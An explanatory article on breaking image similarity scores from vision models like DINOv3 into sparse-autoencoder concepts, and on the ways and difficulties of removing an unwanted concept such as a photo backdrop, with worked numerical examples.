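# Removing a concept's contribution from an image similarity score, and choosing fine-tuning data by concept

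## What it means to take a concept out of an image similarity score

An image similarity score measures how alike two pictures are. Image search, face recognition and clothing recommendation all depend on such scores. In most current systems, a neural network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and the system compares the lists. This often works well, but the score doesn't show why two pictures were rated as alike. Two photos of shirts can get a high score because both shirts have stripes, or because both shirts are in front of the same pale wall.

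Researchers have found ways to break an image similarity score down into contributions from concepts, which are visual patterns that people can recognise, such as stripes, a neckline or a plain backdrop. Someone who sees how much a plain backdrop adds to a score may well want to remove it, but removing a concept can mean more than one thing.

*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) examines pictures of a striped shirt and a striped blouse, to which the vision model DINOv3 gives a high similarity score, and ranks 1,500 concepts by how much each contributed to that score. Stripes (c1184) contributed most. The rest of the top five were the neckline (c980), shirt patterns (c917), curves (713) and c1245, which appears to encode the contrast between a garment and its background. A shopper could mean any of the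 first four by "similar", but the contrast with the background comes from how the garment was photographed.

The finding did not surprise Roberts and colleagues, since nobody had adapted DINOv3 to fashion. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) trained the model at Meta without human labels, mostly on 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. They wanted balanced coverage of everything that appears on the web, and nothing in such training makes a neckline count for more than a backdrop.

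Roberts and colleagues suggest, in one sentence, that a designer could either choose data for fine-tuning (further training of the model) so that concept c1245 has less influence, or remove its contribution to the similarity entirely.

### Embeddings and scores

A pretrained vision model, called the backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called its embedding. The largest DINOv3 model produces embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Siméoni and colleagues intended people to use it frozen, with its weights unchanged, so that one model can serve many tasks.

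Write $a$ for the embedding of one image and $b$ for that of another. Three scores are common:

$$a\cdot b=\sum_j a_j b_j,\qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},\qquad -\|a-b\|.$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Negative Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors with a minus sign, so a higher score still means more alike.

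As a toy example, suppose each image has three numbers, with $a=(8,1,4)$ for the shirt and $b=(7,4,4)$ for the blouse. The dot product is $56+4+16=76$. Both vectors have length 9, so the cosine is $76/81$, or about 0.94. The distance is $\sqrt{1+9+0}\approx 3.16$, so the third score is about −3.16.

None of these numbers guarantees that the pictures share visible content. Cosine similarity is often a useful stand-in for shared meaning in ordinary photographs, but *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty images that retrieve chosen targets under DINOv3.

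### Concepts as directions

To take a concept out of an embedding, one first has to say where in the embedding it is. The working assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction, and that an embedding is roughly a sum of a few such directions in different amounts:

$$a\approx\sum_i u_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is the concept direction, a vector with as many entries as the embedding. The activation $u_i$ is a number that measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in this image. The same set of directions, called the dictionary, is used for every image, so only the activations change from image to image.

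In the toy example, let the direction for stripes be $(1,0,0)$, for neckline $(0,1,0)$ and for backdrop contrast $(0.6,0,0.8)$. Give the shirt activations of 5, 1 and 5:

$$5\,(1,0,0)+1\,(0,1,0)+5\,(0.6,0,0.8)=(8,1,4).$$

Activations of 4, 4 and 5 give the blouse embedding, $(7,4,4)$. The backdrop is equally strong in both pictures. Its direction partly overlaps the stripes direction, so part of the first entry in each embedding comes from the backdrop and part from the stripes. Such overlap is normal because a dictionary usually holds more directions than the embedding has entries, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

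In practice, a sparse autoencoder, a small network that sits on top of the backbone, learns the dictionary from the embeddings of many images. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual form. An encoder maps each embedding to a much longer list of activations, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each activation by its direction and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding. Training makes the rebuilt embedding match the original as closely as possible. To keep most activations at zero, training can penalize their size, as in the baseline version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), or the encoder can keep only the largest few, a rule known as TopK. Roberts and colleagues used a TopK autoencoder for the shirt and blouse.

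The autoencoder identifies each concept only by a number, and people name it afterwards by looking at the image patches that activate it most. Roberts and colleagues had decent evidence that c1184 represents stripes, with four patches of stripes and a heatmap that lined up with the stripes on the shirt. "Contrast between garment and background" is a more tentative reading of c1245. The aim is for each concept to respond to one nameable thing, but some respond to several unrelated things, and a designer who deletes such a concept deletes all of them.

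The $\approx$ sign is needed because the dictionary leaves part of each embedding unexplained, and a concept that does not behave like a direction may not show up. Roberts and colleagues cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) among the work that questions this linear assumption. They treat linearity as a first approximation and accept that it may miss abstract or relational similarities.

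### How the method developed

The idea of treating a concept as a direction inside a vision model goes back to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which studied classifiers. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". The analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, records its internal values, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by those values. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped". If moving the internal values slightly along this vector raises the network's score for "zebra", that prediction is sensitive to stripes.

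The method doesn't require retraining the network, and Kim and colleagues report that about 30 images from a search engine can be enough to define a concept. But the analyst has to think of the concept beforehand, and few people studying shirts would think to collect examples of "contrast with the backdrop".

Explaining image similarity is more complicated than explaining a classification, because the explanation depends on both images. In *Why do These Match?* (2020), Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first attribute-based explanations of image similarity. One example pairs a necklace with a ring. A heatmap that highlights the necklace is correct but useless, because the picture contains nothing else, whereas the attribute "golden" explains the match. The explanations could also differ by direction. The necklace might match the ring because it is golden,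 while the ring might match the necklace because it contains black. The attributes came from labelled lists, 205 for fashion products and 85 for animals, and the similarity model stayed fixed.

A learned dictionary removes the need for the labelled list. In April 2026, Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues introduced a score called CSIM in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*. Instead of comparing the two images' embeddings, CSIM takes the cosine between their activations, which are lists of concept strengths. A user can remove any concept from the comparison by giving it a weight of zero. For their demonstrations, the researchers learned 100 concepts from fashion photographs and selected 59 by hand, so people still had to judge which concepts belonged.

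CSIM is a new score, so a company whose search engine uses the cosine of DINOv3 embeddings would have to switch to it. The method in the July 2026 paper by Roberts and colleagues explains whatever score is already in use. For each concept, they subtract its activation times its direction from the first image's embedding and record how far the score drops. They then restore the first embedding, do the same to the second, and add the two drops. The sums, one per concept, form the explanation vector for the pair. A large positive entry means that the score depends heavily on that concept. The method works with any of the three scores above because it only has to recompute the score. It also treats both images alike, so the explanation is the same whichever image comes first.

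### Three things that removal can mean

"Remove the background concept" could mean changing the score, the stored embeddings or the model. These changes differ in how much work they take and in what else they affect.

Changing the score is the lightest option because the backbone and the stored embeddings stay the same. The concept is left out only when images are compared, as with CSIM's zero weights. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar method for text search, which sets a concept's activation to zero in the query, rebuilds the query's embedding from the remaining activations, and searches with the result. Such an edit can apply to one search and not the next, so a shopper can ignore the backdrop while a picture editor, who may want matching backdrops, keeps it.

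Rebuilding an embedding from the dictionary loses everything the dictionary failed to capture, but subtracting one concept from the original embedding keeps that remainder.

A search system normally computes its embeddings once and stores them, so an operator could instead edit the stored vectors. In the toy example, the shirt's entry would change from $(8,1,4)$ to $(5,1,0)$. If the operator makes the same edit to every image, queries included, the scores are exactly the same as if the system made the edit at comparison time. But any other tool that uses the stored vectors, such as one that groups images or a classifier that sorts them into categories, would then also work without the concept, whether or not anyone wanted that.

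Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) study this side effect in *SwordBench*. They edit the final embeddings of three frozen backbones by projection, which removes everything along the concept direction, including any part that comes from other concepts. In the toy example, that would include some of the stripes. They then pass the edited embeddings to a small classifier and measure, among other things, whether it gets worse on images that never contained the concept.

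The remaining option is to change the model's weights by fine-tuning. Editing the score or the index leaves the backbone as responsive to backdrops as before, so every new photograph needs the same correction. Successful fine-tuning would make the backdrop matter less in the embeddings themselves. However, every stored embedding would have to be recomputed, and the dictionary might no longer be reliable, because the autoencoder learned it from the old backbone's embeddings.

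Early precedents come from classifiers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The paper addresses classifiers that rely on a similarly irrelevant cue, such as an artifact that appears only in one class's training images. It proposes adding the artifact's direction to some examples of the other class and continuing training, so that the artifact no longer separates the two.

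Retraining is not always necessary. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares retraining with projecting the artifact out, and describes a setting in which projection needs no fine-tuning but the other method does. Whether this holds depends on the shape of the classifier's learned boundary between classes. A similarity score has no such boundary, so the result is only suggestive for image search.

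### What the July 2026 paper tested

Roberts and colleagues used concept removal to test an explanation of similarity scores. They asked whether removing a concept that two images share lowers the score, and whether the edited embeddings still resemble those of real images. They also asked whether the explanation vector holds enough information to predict the score. They ran the experiments on six frozen backbones, with fashion photographs and synthetic collages of four small pictures each.

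Two parts of the paper resemble tests of the remedies but do not test them. One is a retrieval task in which the user supplies a pair of images and wants others that match for the same reasons. The system ranks candidates by comparing their explanation vectors with that of the original pair. For a striped pair, it finds striped shirts where the plain cosine baseline returns unpatterned ones. But the task removes no concept from the score, so c1245 would still be included with the rest.

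The other is an appendix experiment with "domain-adapted" embeddings. Roberts and colleagues learned a matrix that reweights the embeddings of the collages so that the cosine between two collages follows how many known concepts they share. This is a kind of training, but it leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and does not involve choosing images by concept.

The paper includes no search system run with c1245 removed and no backbone fine-tuned to rely on it less. The evidence that either remedy works therefore has to come largely from other studies, many of which study classifiers or text search rather than image search.

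## Building a dictionary of concepts that can be edited

Before editing the score, the stored embeddings or the model, a designer has to find a direction that represents the unwanted concept and little else. This direction has to be learned through training because nobody can write it by hand, and the choices made in training determine how much a later removal takes away.

### Choosing the layer and the images

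An autoencoder could learn from the vectors at any layer of a vision model, but to edit a similarity score, the dictionary has to describe the same vectors that the score compares. Roberts and colleagues used the penultimate layer, with one vector per image, partly because they hoped to get more stable concepts. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead decomposed the 261 vectors that DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, produces for each image. Most of these vectors describe one small patch each, and directions learned from patches may not work on the single vector that a search index stores for each image.

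The training images have to vary in the concept the designer cares about. An autoencoder usually adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, and that vector can encode whatever all the images share. If every photograph had the same pale wall behind it, the dictionary would not need an entry for the wall.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of images affects concept vectors learned from labelled examples, the older method of Kim and colleagues. Using one scene classifier, they learned a vector for each of 32 concepts from each of two labelled photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Most of the vectors detected their concept well within their own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08, close to that of a right angle. They suspect the cause is differences in what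 the collections contain. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

They didn't test autoencoders, but the result matters for editing because many different directions can detect a concept, and subtracting one may not remove what the others detect. They advise using images that resemble the model's training data. For a shop's search engine, the shop's catalogue seems at least as important, since the operator will be editing its embeddings.

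A concept dictionary learned from one collection of fashion images can work on a somewhat different one. For CSIM, Roberts and colleagues learned concepts only from VITON-HD, a collection of photographs of upper-body garments, and applied them to Dress Code, which has different clothing styles, poses and backgrounds. Reweighting the concepts still moved the average similarity in the intended direction in all five of their examples.

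### Training the autoencoder

Stack the embeddings of $n$ images as the rows of a matrix $A$. The autoencoder looks for a matrix $U$ of activations, with one row per image, and a matrix $V$ of concept directions, with one column per concept, that solve

$$\min_{U,V}\ \|A-UV^\top\|_F^2.$$

The expression inside is the sum of the squared differences between every entry of the real embeddings and every entry of the rebuilt ones.

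This objective alone doesn't pick out useful concepts, because for any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $U$ with $UR$ and $V$ with $VR^{-\top}$ gives the same product and so the same error. For example, the toy shirt $(8,1,4)$ can be written as 5 parts stripes, 1 part neckline and 5 parts backdrop, or as 8, 1 and 4 parts of the plain axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, a dictionary with no backdrop entry. A photograph of the bare backdrop, $(3,0,4)$, needs one active concept in the first dictionary and two in the second, so a method that favors sparsity, meaning few active concepts, will select the first.

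The autoencoder computes the activations in one step:

$$u=g(W^\top a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=Vu+b_d.$$

Training sets the weights $W$, the directions $V$ and the two constant vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$. The function $g$ turns raw outputs into activations, and the three variants Roberts and colleagues tried differ mainly in $g$. Suppose the shirt's raw outputs are 5, 1 and 5 for the three familiar concepts, 0.4 for a fourth and −2 for a fifth.

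A vanilla autoencoder sets negative outputs to zero (a function called ReLU) and adds a penalty to the error, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. Here the sum is 11.4. The penalty lowers strong activations as well as weak ones, so subtracting a concept can leave some of it behind. If training produced an activation of 4.5 for the backdrop instead of 5, a tenth of the backdrop would remain.

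A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest outputs, so it needs no penalty. With $k=3$ it keeps 5, 1 and 5, and with $k=2$ it drops the 1, which is the neckline. The number $k$ is the same for every image, however plain or busy.

JumpReLU gives each concept a learned threshold. Outputs above the threshold stay unchanged and the rest become zero, so with thresholds of 0.5 the shirt again keeps 5, 1 and 5. The number of active concepts can differ between images. The penalty counts the active concepts. A count has no slope that training can use, so the training procedure substitutes an approximate one.

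These differences affect which concepts an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU concept is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only what such a boundary separates from everything else. TopK makes concepts compete and separates them by angle, which is more flexible, but its fixed $k$ implicitly assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Changing the variant can therefore reveal new concepts and hide old ones, so a designer who finds no backdrop concept with one autoencoder may find one with another.

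None of the variants rebuilds the embeddings perfectly. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2 and recovered about 84% of the variance with the vanilla autoencoder and about 90% with TopK and JumpReLU. If the part a dictionary doesn't rebuild contains any trace of the backdrop, that trace remains after subtraction.

### Setting the number of concepts

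The designer fixes the number of concepts before training, and no formula gives the right number. Roberts and colleagues call it notoriously difficult to tune. They used 10 concepts for their synthetic collages because they had built them from ten classes. For fashion photographs they chose 1,500, because the closeness of edited embeddings to real ones had nearly levelled off at that size. The CSIM study used two sizes for the same photographs. It used 1,000 concepts, chosen through a search over settings, for a robustness test, and 100 for the demonstrations in which people adjusted the score by hand.

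If a dictionary is too small, one entry may have to cover several concepts. In the toy example, a single direction might represent both stripes and backdrop. That entry would account for $(8,0,4)$ of the shirt, so a designer who removed it to get rid of the wall would also lose the stripes, leaving only the neckline, $(0,1,0)$.

A large dictionary has the opposite problem: it can split one concept across several entries. Suppose it holds two near-identical backdrop entries, with activations of 3 and 2. Removing the first takes away only three fifths of the backdrop, and $(1.2,0,1.6)$ remains in the embedding. The 1,500-concept dictionary appears to have some of this splitting. Besides the stripe concept c1184, Roberts and colleagues interpret c467 as "striped long-sleeve shirt", so removing c1184 would probably leave a good deal of stripe in the score. They also interpret both c1316 and c1472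 as printed T-shirts of some kind. Nobody has reported whether c1245, the contrast between garment and background, is split too.

A dictionary can also split opposites into separate entries, because activations can't be negative and so one direction can't represent both ends of a scale. Fel and colleagues found pairs of DINOv2 concepts that point in almost exactly opposite directions. A scale from dark to bright backdrops could take two entries, and removing one would leave the other.

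One answer is to look for a set of entries from the start, as *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does for an image generator. The method ranks the autoencoder's entries by how much more they activate on, say, the horses in a set of pictures than on other objects. A simple classifier then separates horse patches from the rest using only the top-ranked entries. The method keeps the smallest number of entries, up to 64, that gives the classifier 95% of its accuracy with the full dictionary. Baker tested the selected sets by adding and removing objects in generated pictures, not on similarity scores, but the selection step would work on any backbone for which someone can mark the concept in a few images.

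Larger is not always safer, either. At 2,000 concepts the explanation vectors of Roberts and colleagues stopped predicting the similarity score.

### Naming the concepts, and rejecting some

People name each learned concept by looking at the image crops that activate it most. For example, c1184 is named for the stripes in its crops. If the crops have no visible feature in common, the concept gets no name.

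The kind of edit determines what happens to a nameless concept. In CSIM, a rejected concept drops out of the score. When Roberts and colleagues kept only their 59 hand-picked concepts, the average similarity changed by at most 0.03 in five comparisons. Subtraction instead leaves a rejected concept in place, so it still contributes to the score.

Top-activating crops can be especially misleading for backgrounds. Fel and colleagues found that image classification with DINOv2 relies on what they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which activate everywhere in a picture except on the object in question. The crops for such a concept would show walls, grass and sky, so a designer might well label it "background" and delete it, even though its activation indicates that the object is present. It is unknown whether c1245 is like this. Comparing whole images where c1245 is strong with ones where it is weak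 could show whether the backdrop or the garment explains the difference.

Software such as CLIP-Dissect can propose a name for each concept by finding the best match in a fixed list of words. But names from labelled data depend on the dataset used. Ramaswamy and colleagues used another automatic method to label 123 units of their scene classifier with two photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the units got very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

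People can also use only a limited number of concept names. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised about 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, and about 57% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32. A dictionary of 1,500 concepts is far larger, so a designer needs to rank them by contribution and inspect only the top of the list.

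Even a well-named concept may be a poor handle. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 concepts on CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions. They scored each concept twice. The first score measured how well CLIP-Dissect could name it. For the second, they took a blank white image, set the concept's activation to a fixed value, passed the result to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, and asked for one word describing the picture. A concept counted as steerable if the word was close to its name. Taking the average of each score as the cut-off, they found:

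| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to name | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Easy to name | 19.87% | 18.84% |

So under a fifth of the concepts were both easy to name and steerable, though the exact share depends on the cut-offs, which are only averages. About 39% were easy to name and about 44% were steerable, so about 17% would be both if the two properties were unrelated. The actual share is barely higher, so in Kulkarni and colleagues' results, a clear name did little to predict whether changing a concept would have the expected effect.

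The experiment adds a concept to an empty picture, but a designer wants to remove one from a full picture, and a concept that works well for adding could work badly for removing, or the reverse. The experiment is still a reason not to treat four convincing crops as evidence that a removal will work.

The dictionary may also lack the concept a designer wants. The same autoencoder, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists drawn from ImageNet categories. To address this, Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring concepts and trained a small additional set for names supplied by the user. This raised their naming scores by 32.1% and their steering scores by 14.5% on average. A designer who already knows that the backdrop is the problem may find it easier to supply that concept than to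 search for it in the dictionary.

### Checking the dictionary where the answer is known

Fashion photographs don't come with a list of the concepts in them, so Roberts and colleagues built a test set that does. Each picture in Multi-CIFAR-10 is a two-by-two collage of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection whose ten classes, such as airplane, bird and car, serve as the concepts. They enlarged each photograph from 32 to 112 pixels a side, making each collage 224 by 224 pixels. The paper's main text describes one photograph per class, but its appendix describes ten per class.

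The first check is whether a single concept in the dictionary can identify each class. For every class, the researchers look for the one entry and the one threshold that best separate the collages containing that class from the others, and then average the accuracy over the ten classes. They trained on 2,000 collages, tested on 1,000, and repeated this 50 times with different random seeds. The best settings for each combination gave these averages:

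| Backbone | Vanilla | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.995 |
| DINOv2 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| DINOv3 | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.988 |
| ResNet | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.982 |
| SigLIP | 0.979 | 0.954 | 0.901 |
| ViT | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.998 |

TopK scored 1.000 on all six backbones with the domain-adapted embeddings, which a learned matrix had already rearranged around the ten classes. For comparison, if there is one photograph per class, each class appears in 40% of the collages, so a rule that always answered "absent" would score 0.60.

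The second check is a swap. Take two collages with embeddings $a$ and $b$ that differ in one photograph each, where concept 1 appears only in the first and concept 2 only in the second. Exchange the two contributions:

$$a'=a-u_1v_1+u_2v_2,\qquad b'=b-u_2v_2+u_1v_1.$$

Here $u_1$ is the activation of concept 1 in the first collage and $u_2$ is that of concept 2 in the second. If the dictionary has captured the concepts, each collage has turned into the other, and the similarity score should not change. Roberts and colleagues ran this test on pairs that differed in two, four or six photographs. The median difference from the original score was within 10% for every autoencoder with cosine similarity, and in nearly all cases with Euclidean distance. TopK came closest, and the error in cosine similarity grew with the number of swaps. The researchers didn't expect perfect recovery, because the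 concepts don't encode where a photograph sits in the collage.

The swap test can catch an edit that damages the embeddings, but it can't distinguish a complete exchange from one that moved only part of each concept. The target is the pair's own original score, so an edit that did nothing would pass perfectly. In the toy example, exchanging the stripes and neckline contributions turns the shirt into $(7,4,4)$ and the blouse into $(8,1,4)$, and the dot product is 76, the same as if both embeddings were left alone.

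The collages are also a very favourable test. The researchers gave the autoencoder ten entries because they knew there were ten concepts, and set $k$ to 4 because they knew each collage held four photographs. Each class looks the same or nearly the same every time it appears, and fills its own quarter of the picture. They also restricted their experiments to autoencoders in which each entry stood for a single class. In a fashion photograph, the number of concepts is unknown, necklines vary in depth, and striped shirts may happen to hang in front of pale walls more often than plain ones do. Even with the collages, the truck and car concepts overlapped.

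*Archetypal SAE* has a similar but harder benchmark, which inspired Multi-CIFAR-10. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of four-object collages, each set drawn from 9 to 20 objects of one kind, such as gems, and again gave the dictionary as many entries as there were objects. On the same accuracy measure, the vanilla, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders scored only about 0.80 to 0.83. Two gems look more alike than an airplane and a bird, which may explain much of the gap, though heavy tuning probably also raised the scores on Multi-CIFAR-10. The lower figures seem the better guide to how the autoencoders would perform on clothing, where many concepts are variations on one another.

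### Whether a second training run finds the same concepts

If a designer removes c1245 and a colleague later retrains the autoencoder on the same photographs, the number 1245 will refer to something else. That is only a nuisance. A more serious problem is that the new dictionary may have no entry matching the old c1245.

Fel and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained each kind of autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared the dictionaries by pairing up their directions as favourably as possible:

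$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} v_i\cdot v'_{\pi(i)}.$$

All directions have length 1, $c$ is the number of concepts, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing between the two dictionaries. Identical dictionaries score 1. On DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, the vanilla autoencoder scored 0.710, TopK 0.542 and JumpReLU 0.539. Fel and colleagues suggest that a score near 0.5 roughly means that half of the concepts reappear and the other half are new. The same average could also result from every concept shifting somewhat. Either case is a concern for someone about to delete an entry.

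Their remedy is the archetypal autoencoder, which builds each concept direction out of real data. They first group all the embeddings into 32,000 clusters with centres $m_j$, and then require that

$$v_i=\sum_j w_{ij}m_j+r_i,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

Each direction is a weighted average of typical embeddings plus a small, bounded correction $r_i$. This version scored 0.927 for stability and rebuilt the embeddings almost exactly as well as TopK. On the gem-like collages, it scored about 0.94 to 0.96, much higher than the standard autoencoders.

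The archetypal dictionary may have a drawback for removal. Its two most similar directions had a cosine of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK, and Fel and colleagues count a lower figure as better. If a designer subtracts one of two nearly parallel directions, most of the concept may remain under the other.

CSIM used archetypal autoencoders, but the July 2026 paper returned to standard ones. Roberts and colleagues address the concern about stability by citing their choice of layer and the recovery accuracies on the collages. Those accuracies stay high over 50 repeats, but they cover only ten entries for ten known classes. The paper doesn't test whether c1245 would reappear in a second run with 1,500 concepts. A designer can check this with little compute by training several autoencoders and keeping only concepts that have a close match in most of them.

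### Concepts that are not single directions

Instability might also arise because some concepts don't fit a single direction. Hindupur and colleagues give the example of days of the week, which language models represent as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so a single direction can't capture them.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines how an autoencoder represents such curved shapes, called manifolds. Ideally, a few entries would span the whole shape and activate together. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers instead found the shape spread over many partly redundant entries, each responding to its own stretch. They call this dilution. For calendar years, some entries tracked the decade and others the final digit. There are many equally good ways to cover a curve with overlapping pieces, which would explain why two runs give different dictionaries.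 Dilution would also explain why changing a single entry is often ineffective, because the edit would push the embedding off the curve instead of along it.

This evidence comes from a language model and synthetic data, so it is unclear how far it applies to clothing photographs. But colour, sleeve length and backdrop brightness all vary continuously, so they would be natural candidates.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* provides some direct evidence for vision models. Fel and colleagues used the idea that concepts are directions as a "working baseline" and learned 32,000 directions, which recovered more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2. But they found that the directions cluster more than the theory predicts. They propose instead that each patch vector is a sum of several blends, each between a few typical examples, so that a patch might be a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. If so, a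 concept is a bounded region around a typical example, and subtracting enough of a direction moves the vector out of that region.

Roberts and colleagues treat linearity as a first approximation. This seems reasonable for explaining scores, where a concept that accounts for most of an effect is already informative. Removing a concept requires a more accurate approximation, because any part of the concept that the direction misses still contributes to the score.

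If a concept spreads over several entries, the designer has to find them all. The manifold study compared five ways of grouping such entries. The cosine between directions failed to recover the groups, while two measures based on which entries activate together, or rarely activate together, worked best. For c1245, the designer would look through the images for concepts that tend to appear with it or in its place, then test removing the whole group.

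## Computing how much each concept contributes to a score

To tell whether the backdrop distorts a search, a designer needs to know how much the backdrop concept changes the similarity score of a pair of images, not just how strongly it activates in each one. Roberts and colleagues measure this effect by removing the concept from one image at a time.

### Subtracting one concept at a time

Write $f$ for the similarity score, and $u_k^a$ and $u_k^b$ for the activations of concept $k$ in the two images. The entry for concept $k$ in the explanation vector is

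$$e_k(a,b)=\big[f(a,b)-f(a-u_k^a v_k,\;b)\big]+\big[f(a,b)-f(a,\;b-u_k^b v_k)\big].$$

Each bracket is how much the score falls when concept $k$ is removed from one image and the other is left unchanged. A negative entry means that removing the concept raised the score on balance. If the concept is inactive in both images, removing it changes nothing and the entry is exactly zero, so we only need to compute entries for concepts active in at least one image.

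Since all three scores satisfy $f(a,b)=f(b,a)$, swapping the images only swaps the two brackets. The sum stays the same, so the explanation is symmetric. However, the sum doesn't show how the two falls differ, and one image can depend on a concept much more than the other does.

The concept is removed from one image at a time because removing it from both can hide its effect on the score. Plummer and colleagues, who altered pixels instead of embeddings, gave the example of two garments that match because both have a special button. Masking one button lowers the score, but masking both leaves two buttonless garments, which match again.

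### A worked example

Take the three toy directions again: stripes $(1,0,0)$, neckline $(0,1,0)$ and background $(0.6,0,0.8)$. Image A is a striped top and image B is a plain one with a similar neckline, photographed against the same wall. In that order, A has activations of 2, 1 and 2, and B has 0, 1 and 2. Assuming that the dictionary rebuilds both embeddings exactly,

$$a=(3.2,\,1,\,1.6),\qquad b=(1.2,\,1,\,1.6).$$

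The dot product is $3.84+1+2.56=7.4$. The lengths are about 3.715 and 2.236, so the cosine is about 0.891.

To get the background entry for the dot product, first subtract $2\,(0.6,0,0.8)$ from $a$. That leaves $(2,1,0)$, whose dot product with $b$ is 3.4, a fall of 4.0. Then restore $a$ and subtract the same amount from $b$, which leaves $(0,1,0)$. Its dot product with $a$ is 1, a fall of 6.4. The entry is $4.0+6.4=10.4$. The same steps for every concept and both scores give:

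| | Dot product: fall from A | Fall from B | Entry | Cosine: fall from A | Fall from B | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | −0.109 | 0 | −0.109 |
| Neckline | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.120 |
| Background | 4.0 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 0.211 | 0.622 | 0.833 |
| Sum | 7.4 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 0.193 | 0.651 | 0.844 |

Background has by far the largest entry under both scores. Under the dot product, stripes have a positive entry even though image B has no stripes, and that entry is larger than the one for the neckline, which both images have. This happens because the directions overlap. The first number in $b$, 1.2, comes entirely from the background, but the dot product multiplies it by everything in the first position of $a$, including the 2 that comes from A's stripes, which gives $2\times1.2=2.4$. So a positive entry doesn't show that the two images share the concept.

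Under cosine, the entry's sign flips to negative. Subtracting the stripes from $a$ leaves $(1.2,1,1.6)$, which is exactly $b$, so the cosine rises from 0.891 to 1. This matches how a person would compare the two tops, since they differ only in the stripes. The dot product fell because the subtraction also shortened $a$ from 3.715 to 2.236, and the dot product increases with length. Negative Euclidean distance also gives a negative entry, −2, because removing the stripes reduces the distance from 2 to 0.

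Roberts and colleagues found a similar overlap in real embeddings. They compared two collages that shared two photographs and differed in the other two, and removed the truck concept from the one that contained a truck. The similarity dropped even though the other collage had a car and no truck. Trucks and cars both have wheels and windows, so removing the truck concept also removed part of the resemblance to the car. The researchers therefore excluded concepts that contribute to dissimilarity from their test of how removal affects the score. They expect this to happen less with larger dictionaries, whose concepts can be more specific than "truck", but they still consider it a realistic problem.

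### When the entries add up to the score

In the table, each column of falls for the dot product sums to 7.4, which is the score itself, and the entries sum to 14.8. Roberts and colleagues prove that this always happens for a dot product if the dictionary rebuilds both embeddings exactly. They call the property completeness. When concept $k$ leaves the first image, the fall is

$$a\cdot b-(a-u_k^a v_k)\cdot b=u_k^a\,(v_k\cdot b).$$

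The fall for the second image is $u_k^b\,(v_k\cdot a)$ by the same step. Adding over all concepts gives

$$\sum_k e_k=\Big(\sum_k u_k^a v_k\Big)\cdot b+\Big(\sum_k u_k^b v_k\Big)\cdot a=a\cdot b+b\cdot a=2\,(a\cdot b),$$

because each sum in brackets is an embedding rebuilt from its concepts.

The factor of two arises because the explanation vector counts every term of the dot product twice. The dot product has one term for each pairing of a concept in A with a concept in B. Background with background gives 4, neckline with neckline gives 1, and A's stripes with B's background give 2.4, for a total of 7.4. A term that involves a single concept is added twice to that concept's score, so the neckline gets 2. The mixed term of 2.4 is added once to stripes and once to background, so background gets $8+2.4=10.4$. Background's share of the sum, about 70%, therefore includes its overlap with stripes.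 Removing the background from both images would lower the dot product by 6.4, not 10.4.

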